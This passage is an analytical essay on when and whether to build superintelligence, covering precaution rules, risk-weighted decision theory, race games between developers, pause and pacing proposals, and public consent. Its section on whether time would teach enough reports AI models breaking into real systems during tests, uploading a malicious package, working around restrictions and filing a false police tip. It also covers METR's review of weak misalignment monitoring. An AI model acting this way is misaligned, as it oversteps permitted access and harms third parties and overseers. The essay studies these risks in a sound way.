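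Some versions of the precautionary principle avoid the conflict by comparing probabilities. One requires people always to prefer the act that is less likely to be fatal. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that such principles contradict other requirements of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* disputes three of Peterson's premises. Even if this reply succeeds, the version is too strict to guide decisions about AI, because it would require people to give up a cure for cancer to lower the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion.

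In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein still supported precaution, but under narrower principles for two kinds of harm. When harm is irreversible, people should pay something to keep their options open, which is the idea behind quasi-option value. When harm is catastrophic, they should treat precaution as insurance and be willing to pay more than the expected loss. They should also check that the insurance is not too expensive and does not create a catastrophic risk of its own.

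This is better advice than maximin, because people can follow it even when they badly want the benefits they are postponing. It does require some idea of how much would be lost by waiting. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent every death, so that a ten-year delay would lead to 620 million deaths, or 7.5% of the people now alive. If we count every life equally and ignore future generations, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 7.5 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only half of the deaths, a reduction of 3.7 points is enough. People can make this judgement without knowing whether the risk starts at 20% or 60%, as long as they have some idea of how far the delay would reduce it.

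### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman gave a mathematical reason to worry about extreme outcomes in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His "dismal theorem" concerns dangers with thick tails, meaning that very large disasters are only somewhat less likely than large ones. In an invented example, a disaster that is ten times worse might be 20 times less likely if the tail is thin, but only five times less likely if it is thick.

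| Damage | Chance, thin tail | Chance × damage | Chance, thick tail | Chance × damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.05 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.025% | 0.025 | 0.4% | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.00125% | 0.0125 | 0.08% | 0.8 |

If the rows continue forever, the expected damage in the thin-tailed case adds up to 0.2. In the thick-tailed case, each row adds more than the one before, so the total grows without limit. In that case, people should be willing to give up almost anything to reduce the danger.

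Weitzman argued that probability distributions have thick tails when people have little experience to learn from, because they cannot tell from a short record how extreme events might become. He was writing mainly about climate change but listed runaway computer systems among comparable dangers. Nobody has any experience of superintelligence, so by his reasoning the distribution of its possible outcomes should have a very thick tail.

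However, the possible loss is limited if death is the worst thing that can happen. On Jones's scale, where a year of life is worth 6 and being dead is worth 0, nobody can lose more than 6 per year, so the expected loss from a 5% risk of death is finite. The loss is unlimited only if fates can get worse than death without limit, or if people count the lost lives of future generations without an upper bound. Weitzman knew that a limit on the possible loss would make the answer finite, but he thought the answer would then depend heavily on the limit, which people could not set with any confidence.

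William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the theorem holds only under special conditions. He also argued that people who took it at face value would face an endless list of infinitely bad possibilities, and could not spend almost everything on preventing each one.

The possible benefits of superintelligence may have a thick tail too. If someone gives a small chance to a future with 10²³ good lives, a slightly smaller chance to one with 10³⁸, and so on, the expected gain also grows without limit. Subtracting an infinite loss from an infinite gain gives no answer. Weitzman's model avoids this because extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer, which makes gains count for less than losses. But on an impersonal view that adds up good lives, the billionth life is worth as much as the first. The theorem therefore supports caution only for people who limit how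 good the future could be but not how bad. That is a substantial assumption, and Bostrom's estimate of wasted starlight starts from nearly the opposite one.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a rule that lies between maximin and expected value. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, explains it with a birdwatcher called Sheila. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Every new species gives her the same pleasure, so the gamble has the higher expected value, at 50. Yet it seems reasonable for her to prefer the certain 49. Diminishing marginal utility cannot explain this preference, which comes from caring more about avoiding a bad result than about getting the best one.

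In Buchak's theory, known as risk-weighted expected utility, a gamble with two outcomes is worth

worst + *R*(*p*) × (best − worst)

where *p* is the chance of the better outcome and *R* describes the person's attitude to risk. If *R*(*p*) is just *p*, this is ordinary expected value. A cautious person gives the better outcome less weight than its probability, for example by squaring it. With more than two outcomes, people start from the worst and add each improvement in turn, weighted by *R* of the chance of doing at least that well.

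A gamble with a 0.9 chance of 100 and a 0.1 chance of −100 has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. If *R*(*p*) = *p*², the better outcome gets a weight of 0.81 and the gamble is worth −100 + 0.81 × 200 = 62. This person would rather have a certain 70, even though the gamble has the higher expected value.

Risk aversion of this kind can reverse a decision about waiting. In an earlier example, building now had an 80% chance of success. Waiting raised the chance to 95% but lowered the value of success from 100 to 80 for someone with a person-affecting view. Building now had the higher expected value, 80 compared with 76. If the probabilities of success are squared before weighting the outcomes, waiting has the higher value, about 72 compared with 64.

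The same weighting lowers the highest risk that unlimited wealth can justify from 14% to 7.4%. It affects the argument from longer life much less. In Bostrom's go/no-go model, the highest acceptable risk falls only from 97% to 83%, because 1,400 years of life is so much more than 40.

Buchak's rule still needs a probability, so it is not enough on its own when the probability is unknown. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, lists other cautious rules that can help. One is to calculate each option's expected value for every probability in a plausible range and judge the option by the lowest result. Another, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between what people get and the most they could have got if they had known the truth. Unlike maximin, minimax regret treats a missed benefit as a loss.

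The table applies these rules to the earlier example in which success is worth 100, ruin −100 and success after a delay 95. A perfect test during the delay shows whether building would end in ruin. The range of risk covers the middle 90% of the researchers' answers.

| Rule | Build now | Wait for the test | Never build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, 10% risk | 80 | 85.5 | 0 |
| Risk-weighted value, 10% risk | 62 | 77 | 0 |
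| Lowest expected value, 0% to 70% risk | −40 | 28.5 | 0 |
| Worst outcome (maximin) | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 100 | 5 | 100 |

Waiting is at least as good as the alternatives under every rule, because the test works. Without a test, waiting would gain nothing, and the choice would be between building now and never building. The rules give different answers to that choice. A cautious person would still build at a known risk of 10%, but not if the risk could be as high as 70%.

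Pettigrew also discusses an objection to Buchak's theory. Suppose that Sheila's second reserve has 100 new species only if the migration has not started. She later chooses again, between another certain 49 new species and a reserve that has 100 only if the migration has started. If she plays safe both times, she sees 98, although gambling both times would have guaranteed her 100. Pettigrew replies that if she knows about both choices in advance, she will consider them together and take both gambles. Governments that judged each decision about AI separately could make the same mistake by refusing two risks that would have offset each other.

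### When extinction is not the worst outcome

Pettigrew considers a future worse than human extinction, which most arguments for caution treat as the worst result. He imagines four futures: a billion years of happy lives, a middling future, extinction within a century, and a billion years of misery, perhaps with most people enslaved by a small ruling group. The miserable future is as bad as the happy one is good. He gives the happy future a one-in-a-million chance and the miserable future a one-in-a-billion chance.

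A donor can support a fund that works for a long happy future or one that works for a painless end to humanity. Helping humanity survive makes both happy and miserable futures a little more likely. By expected value, the donor should support survival. But Pettigrew calculates that it is better to support extinction if the donor is moderately risk-averse, for example preferring a certain 35 birds to an even chance of 100 or none.

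With squared weights, for example, the happy future's one-in-a-million chance becomes a weight of one in a trillion, while the miserable future gets a weight of about two in a billion. The miserable future then counts for about 2,000 times as much, even though it is a thousand times less likely.

Pettigrew then extends the conclusion to people who are not risk-averse. He imagines the leader of a group of eight roped climbers, who cannot consult the others and must decide whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five of the eight would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because anyone who exposes others to serious harm should give extra weight to the most cautious among them. Many future people will probably be cautious, so he concludes that everyone should choose cautiously on their behalf. He accepts that many readers will take this result as proof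 that the argument is flawed.

One weak point in Pettigrew's argument is the assumption, in his example, that a gift to the extinction fund lowers the chance of a miserable future by a fifth but the chance of a happy one by only 0.02%. If the gift instead lowered the chances of all the other futures in proportion to their likelihood, it would mostly reduce the chance of the middling future, which is by far the most probable, and supporting survival would be better even with squared weights. Pettigrew's conclusion would then hold only if the miserable future were likelier than about one in a million and the happy one no likelier than he assumes.

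Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the climbing case differently. They think most people want the leader to turn back because it is wrong to expose others to a significant risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, whatever the patient's general attitude to risk. If they are right, the climbing case doesn't support ending humanity, though it does count against launching a dangerous superintelligence that most people have not agreed to.

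They also argue that people cannot sensibly adopt the risk attitudes of future generations, because today's choices affect what those attitudes will be. Suppose a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties, who may be very happy or very unhappy and will grow up cautious. If she waits until her thirties, she will have a different child, who will certainly have a satisfactory life and will grow up to love risk. Either choice is wrong by the standards of the child she ends up having, because the cautious child's attitude favors waiting and the bold child's favors not waiting. Mogensen, in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, adds that there is no known way of combining people's attitudes that gives acceptable results when different choices bring different people into existence.

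Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that even for a very risk-averse person, it would be better to prevent misery directly, for example by working against permanent totalitarianism, than to end humanity. They doubt that everyone would agree to stop having children, so they think any attempt to end humanity would probably be violent and might cause the misery it was meant to prevent. Buchak's own conclusion also differs from Pettigrew's. In a 2019 lecture that he cites, she argued that preventing extinction should come before improving the health of people alive today, which should in turn come before raising the chance of a wonderful distant future.

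These replies answer the case for ending humanity, but cautious people still have to decide what they most want to avoid. Suppose a safety technique makes AI obey whoever commands it, and so makes it much less likely to kill everyone. Cautious people should welcome the technique if extinction is the worst outcome, but if a permanent and cruel dictatorship would be worse, they should want to know who will give the orders before anyone uses it.

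## Whether the choice can be kept open in practice

Rules for caution are useful only if people can actually wait. A company that stops its own work cannot stop its rivals, and if only the careful developers wait, a careless one may build the first superintelligence. Even if everyone waited, the delay would achieve little unless someone used it to make the later attempt safer.

### Two developers who would both rather wait

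Suppose only two developers, A and B, can build superintelligence. If both wait, a later attempt has a 95% chance of success, and success is worth 90 to each. If one hurries while the other waits, the chance of success is 80%. Success is worth 100 to the developer that hurried and 50 to the other, which has to live with a rival's superintelligence. If both hurry, they cut corners and the chance falls to 70%. Each is then equally likely to finish first. Failure is worth 0 to both.

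| | B waits | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 85.5, B gets 85.5 | A gets 40, B gets 80 |
| A hurries | A gets 80, B gets 40 | A gets 52.5, B gets 52.5 |

A should do whatever it expects B to do. If B waits, waiting gives A 85.5 points rather than 80, and if B hurries, hurrying gives A 52.5 rather than 40. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a deer only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Even though neither developer is reckless or greedy, fear of being overtaken can leave each 33 points worse off than if they had trusted each other.

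With these numbers, A should wait only if it is at least 69% sure that B will. If A had four such rivals, and any one of them could make waiting fail, each would have to be about 91% likely to wait. Inspections can reduce how sure A needs to be. If they reveal B's training run early enough for A to react, so that A gets 50 instead of 40 when B doesn't wait, A needs to be only 31% sure that B will wait.

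Trust doesn't help if a developer thinks the danger is small. If A puts the risk of hurrying alone at 10% instead of 20%, its expected payoff from doing so is 90, and it will hurry even if it is certain that B will wait. If B thinks the same, both hurry and end up worse off than if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the solution is a penalty for hurrying or evidence that changes a developer's estimate of the risk.

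A developer that is ahead can wait without having to trust anyone else, but only for as long as its lead lasts. Amodei estimates that the leading American labs are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over China is seldom longer than six to twelve months (Parekh 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If Lifland is right, neither a single lab nor the United States as a whole could wait long enough on its own.

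Anthropic has already found it hard to commit to waiting. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments, once required it to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outpaced its safety controls. According to Firstpost, Anthropic removed that requirement from the third version, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not.

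Amodei believes that competition can also push companies towards safety. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This may well work when a company would rather adopt a practice than lose a good engineer. Giving up months of progress is a much larger sacrifice, and in that case competition pushed Anthropic the other way.

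### How a pause could go wrong

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits of AI. For example, if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. If people ignore warnings and no disaster follows, those who gave the warnings will lose credibility.

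A pause can also fail because AI development moves elsewhere instead of stopping. It might go to less cooperative countries or to secret programmes. If the pause exempts national security, it might go to the armed forces, where there is less public oversight and a greater danger of an AI-assisted coup. Countries that sign a treaty may cheat or accuse one another of cheating. The campaign for a pause might also convince governments that AI is a prize worth racing for.

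Dangers can also build up during a pause. If chips and algorithms keep improving, developers could make a sudden leap when the pause ends, before society has had any practice with intermediate systems. In an extreme case, consumer hardware would become powerful enough to run a superintelligence, and nobody could enforce the pause. During the pause, people would also remain exposed to the misuse of existing AI, without help from better systems.

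Bostrom also expects political damage. Officials might write rules that add paperwork without improving safety. A recession could make people see the world as a fight over limited resources, some campaigners could turn violent, and AI companies could unite against their own safety researchers. Governments might build a powerful apparatus of control to enforce the pause, or let a short pause become a permanent ban.

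Bostrom calls these failures "many and quite plausible" but gives no probabilities. Some are also unlikely to occur together, since a movement that has lost all credibility would hardly bring about a permanent worldwide ban. The length of the list is therefore weak evidence against pausing, and someone could list just as many ways that hurrying could go wrong. The list is more useful as a guide to designing a pause.

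Yudkowsky and Soares would address several of these problems with a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. If governments enforced it, work could not move elsewhere, and AI capabilities would not jump when the ban ended. But such a ban would need the strictest enforcement of all and would be the hardest to lift. Bostrom warns that a tightly enforced global ban could lead towards totalitarianism, while a loosely enforced one would leave AI to the least cooperative states. Those dangers matter less to Yudkowsky and Soares, because they are so sure of an AI disaster, than to people who think one unlikely.

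Their treaty would have no time limit. They want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, and they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to manage the transition. That would take at least a generation, so their plan offers little to anyone who is old or ill today.

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This assurance is weaker than the company's old policy because it depends on its leaders changing their minds, whereas the old policy depended on comparing a model's abilities with the company's safeguards.

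Amodei wants to pace AI development rather than pause it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, explains that pacing means choosing how fast to go, and slowing down when institutions can no longer keep up. Pacing would reduce the danger of a sudden leap because people would keep building and using successive systems. But Leicht complains of pacing that "no one knows what that means" in practice. Until someone specifies the speed and how to enforce it, supporters can claim benefits that no actual scheme would deliver, and opponents can attack schemes that nobody has proposed.

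Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead for extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new enforcement authority, and it ends by itself when a rival catches up. If two countries are equally advanced, they could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle. In the payoff table, this kind of inspection lowered the trust needed from 69% to 31%.

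Lifland would go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. He would then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it. Pausing before the talks would use up some of a small American lead, but it would be more believable than a speech because a country that only pretended to want a deal would be unlikely to make that sacrifice.

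### Limits on offer in December 2026

The proposals and commitments from the autumn of 2026 restrict different things. OpenAI's November statement would limit how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold.

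OpenAI recommends measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Stephen Downes (2026), who writes about learning and technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

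For now Downes is right, because nobody has set a limit that could be broken. Altman and Brockman do suggest that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a sensible test, but perplexity doesn't measure how well people can monitor a model. A new model might predict text only slightly better than the last one but be far better at hiding its actions.

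Anthropic's two measures limit how fast it develops AI. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research that would make future models more capable. Parekh notes that safety and security work are exempt, and that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic has also moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January for its next model. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

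Both measures leave Anthropic a lot of room to continue its research. It can use its older models for capability research during the 14 days. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the training delay does not apply to the company's other research and development, so the six-week delay may set progress back by less than six weeks.

Amodei proposes a law that would make companies at or near the frontier wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. These companies would also have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block training as well as releases, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. The law would set further thresholds to stop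 developers from training or deploying models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. A developer might still avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant.

Häggström compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei wanted to slow down to 50, but in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he revised this to 85. He still thinks the only sensible thing to do is stop the car. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that it would take six more generations of Claude for self-improving AI to reach the capabilities he fears. Six of Anthropic's own 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, while six of the law's 60- to 90-day waits would add up to 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei believes could greatly reduce the risk.

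BNN Bloomberg attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. Yet Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have expected a longer wait, but there was no sign that a brief voluntary delay would be ruinous. The rise is even weaker evidence about the effects of a wait of several years.

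According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic might well gain from rules it helped to write, especially since it already has outside evaluators and a newcomer would have to start from nothing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had raised a similar suspicion in June, noting that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public only days before it called for a slowdown.

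But the waiting period would restrict whoever had the most capable model, which by December was arguably Anthropic, and would exempt small companies far from the frontier. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, so Sacks's charge is a reason to have someone else draft the details, but it doesn't show that a wait would fail. The charge may still matter politically. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unfriendly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

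Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training, but it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code does not limit how capable the models may become. It describes the behavior Microsoft wants, which is much easier than showing that a trained model will behave that way.

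Governments have moved more slowly. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. So far the compact has no signatories and no published limit on capability or speed. In the United States, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. The agreement is voluntary, but auditors who checked the same things at every company could give the companies some of the trust they need to cooperate in a stag hunt.

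Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, asked for something close to this in September, after OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some of their work. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. By December, companies had made brief delays that nobody else could enforce, and the longer delays they proposed had not yet been adopted.

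### Whether the time would teach enough

Waiting is worthwhile only if what people learn prevents more expected harm than the delay causes. The October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by the evaluation group METR, gives one indication of how much they still have to learn. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

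METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. The earlier rule for when waiting is worthwhile depends on what share of the ruinous cases tests would catch, and nobody knows that share for present tests. This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to build superintelligence once the tests look good. But METR judged the evidence at one time, not how fast it was improving, so its findings don't show that waiting would be useless.

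The reason METR gave for its reassurance is an argument for delay. If models are safe mainly because they are weak, they become less safe with every gain in capability. Slowing those gains keeps models safer for longer while researchers look for a kind of safety that doesn't depend on weakness.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders with access can therefore learn things that a published report leaves out. This supports Amodei's proposal to put evaluators inside the companies, and it is a reason for caution when judging a lab's safety from what the lab chooses to publish.

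*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents from 2026 in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

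The cases show that an ordinary human mistake can defeat the containment around a capable model, and that the model may not stop when it should. They are poor evidence that AI systems already want to take power, since the models were doing a version of what testers had asked. Other companies had similar trouble, so the problem is evidently not confined to one lab's methods. OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions this episode alongside the malicious package. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

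Anthropic responded by pausing outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly pausing its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The company learned of the fault and acted while the damage was still small. But it learned by running capable models, and it would have learned nothing about this fault if all testing had been paused. This supports pausing at each new level of capability to study existing models.

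A stop also has to last long enough for people to discover problems. In October Anthropic reported further cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction. In one, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police complained that it took two months to detect and report this. A 14-day wait would have ended long before then, while a wait of 60 to 90 days might just have been enough. The time needed would be shorter with better monitoring and longer if an AI deliberately hid its actions.

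How much researchers learn also depends on how many of them work on the problem. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects that include alignment. This reassignment is a better sign than the delay itself. Adler had complained in September that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing, and asked companies to use the extra time to build them.

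Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how much time is needed. Lifland does not think people are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the research. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without argument. No experiment has settled the matter. METR's review slightly supports Lifland's view, since a field that cannot yet confidently rule out misalignment in today's models seems unlikely to be a year away from doing so for superintelligence. If Lifland is right, short waits can reduce the risk but cannot make it very small.

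### Who may accept the risk for everyone

Whoever launches a superintelligence will take a risk on behalf of 8.3 billion people. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. In November 2026 Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. The world still has no institution that could make such a decision, so in practice a few companies and governments are making it.

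Polls give some idea of what people would say. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reports that 64% of American adults hold that view, including majorities of both main parties, while only 8% think AI is developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll cited in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026), 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

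These answers make it hard to claim that Americans have agreed to the present pace. But American adults are only about 3% of the world's people, and Ipsos found in *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America. The American pollsters also didn't ask anyone to weigh the danger against a cure for their illness. A person can think that AI is moving too fast and still accept some risk for the sake of a dying child. People who worry about survival don't necessarily want humans to keep control, since they might be content to live under an AI that was certain to be kind.

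Supporters of speed answer the demand for consent by pointing out that people who would die during a delay have not agreed to the delay, so waiting imposes a decision on them too. This is true, and it shows that unanimous consent can't be a requirement for either course. If every affected person had a veto, people could neither launch a superintelligence nor postpone it.

It is reasonable to require a larger majority for launching a superintelligence than for delaying it. Voters can approve a two-year delay, look at what researchers have learned, and then extend or end it, but no later vote can reverse a launch or a permanent handover of control. The delay is just as final, though, for someone who dies during it. Governments that choose to wait therefore owe such people something in return, and could begin by using existing AI to speed up medical research and by letting seriously ill patients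 try experimental treatments.

A delay that expired unless elected governments renewed it would partly meet the demand for consent. It would also make a permanent ban less likely, because supporters would have to win the argument again at each renewal. But as the expiry date approached, every developer would have to guess whether the others would agree to another term, and the least trusting would start preparing to race.
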